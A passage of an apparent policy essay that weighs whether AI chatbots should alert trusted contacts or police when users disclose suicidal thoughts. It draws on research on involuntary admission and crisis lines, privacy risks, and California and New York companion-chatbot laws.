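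Reiley disagrees. She believes that if her daughter hadn't had the chatbot, more of her distress would have reached her friend, her therapist or her parents. Both arguments could be right about different people, since a private chatbot may replace a friend some users would have told, and may be the only outlet for users who would otherwise tell nobody.

How much lost disclosure would cancel the benefit of alerts? Let *b* be the average benefit to a person in crisis of confiding in the chatbot, *a* the extra benefit if the system also alerts someone, and *f* the share of people who stop confiding because of the alerts. Without alerts, the average benefit is *b*. With them it is (1 − *f*)(*a* + *b*). Alerts therefore do more good than harm when

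*f* < *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If an alert adds as much benefit as the conversation, alerts are worthwhile until half of these people stop confiding. If it adds only a quarter as much, the limit is 20%. If confiding in the chatbot does more harm than good, as Reiley suspects it did for her daughter, *b* is negative and losing some of these conversations does no harm. Nobody has measured any of the three quantities for a chatbot. An opt-in alert should keep *f*, the share who stop confiding, low because people who don't want an alert never face one. But it will miss many of those who hide the most, because they won't opt in.

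### Police visits and involuntary admission

An alert to the police can do much more harm than one to a friend. About one in five of the people American police have shot dead since 2015 showed signs of mental illness, according to the Washington Post's database. That figure covers all kinds of encounters, and the risk from a single welfare check is probably very low. But many visits that injure no one are still frightening or humiliating, and some end in handcuffs. In a statement about Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI said that officers who turn up unannounced can distress a young person, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson PC, a law firm that is suing the company.

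A police visit can also lead to a stay in hospital. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied involuntary admissions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where some doctors admitted people more readily than others and chance largely determined which doctor a person saw. Among people whom only some doctors would have admitted, admission roughly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months, and nearly doubled the risk of being charged with a violent crime. Lost work and housing may be part of the reason. The result doesn't apply to people whom every doctor would have admitted, who may benefit. But many users whom a chatbot company reports based on a few messages would probably be borderline cases.

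Hospital admission helps some people. Ross and colleagues (2024) studied the records of American veterans with suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. They estimated that admission, voluntary or not, lowered the risk of a later attempt for somewhat more than a quarter of the patients and raised it for just under a quarter. Forced admission may also discourage people from seeking help again. Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been forcibly admitted, and most said it had damaged their trust, in some cases so much that they would no longer disclose suicidal feelings.

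Crisis lines have found that they can often avoid force. Gould and colleagues (2016) examined 491 calls to the American national lifeline from people at imminent risk. On about 76% of the calls, the counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe, and on about 25% they sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation. These figures come from the counsellors' own reports, and people who phone a crisis line may be more willing to accept help than B is. Still, the results are a good reason to offer B a live counsellor before anyone calls the police. If B has already begun to act and won't accept help, the argument for sending emergency services is much stronger, because B may otherwise die.

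### Privacy and unsafe contacts

When a conversation is reviewed, a stranger reads something the user may have told no one else, and both A and B lose that privacy. Conversations with a chatbot are not fully confidential even without alerts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and another 28 emergency requests.

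A trusted contact can also become dangerous. Someone may name their partner as the contact and become afraid of them months later. If the partner then learns that the user has talked about suicide, the partner may use it to threaten them or in a custody dispute. Users can change or remove their contact at any time, but a person in a crisis may not remember to. The chatbot could easily remind users occasionally who their contact is and ask, before an alert goes out, whether that person is safe to tell.

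### What the law requires

The main American laws on companion chatbots require operators to refer suicidal users to help, but not to alert anyone else.

| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Duty towards suicidal users | Maintain and publish a protocol that prevents content encouraging suicide or self-harm and refers users at risk to a crisis service | Maintain a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to a crisis service |
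| Reporting | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Both laws also require operators to make clear that the user is talking to a machine, though California requires this only where a reasonable person might be misled. California's definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, so it may well cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. The yearly count will cover only referrals, not missed crises or what happened afterwards. Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026.

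A therapist's duty to protect rests on the relationship with a patient. It is unsettled whether a chatbot company owes strangers a comparable duty, though the Tumbler Ridge cases may decide this. On the Substack kylaleelawyer, a lawyer calls British Columbia's suit a bet on an untested duty of care that could take years to resolve, and argues that the province should simply pass a law requiring companies to report credible threats. Two weeks after the shooting, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged the Canadian government to include chatbots in its online harms legislation. The government has since introduced a wider online harms bill that touches on them. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that OpenAI's promises need legal force.

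A reporting law would take the decision away from companies that have an interest in avoiding bad publicity. It would also encourage them to report too much, because they could be sued over a missed attack but would face almost no consequences for an unnecessary police visit. Limiting the law to threats against other people, defining a threshold, and publishing how many reports proved justified would reduce over-reporting. Such a law would not cover B, who has threatened only self-harm, and in B's case the argument for telling the police is weaker than the argument for waking the sister.
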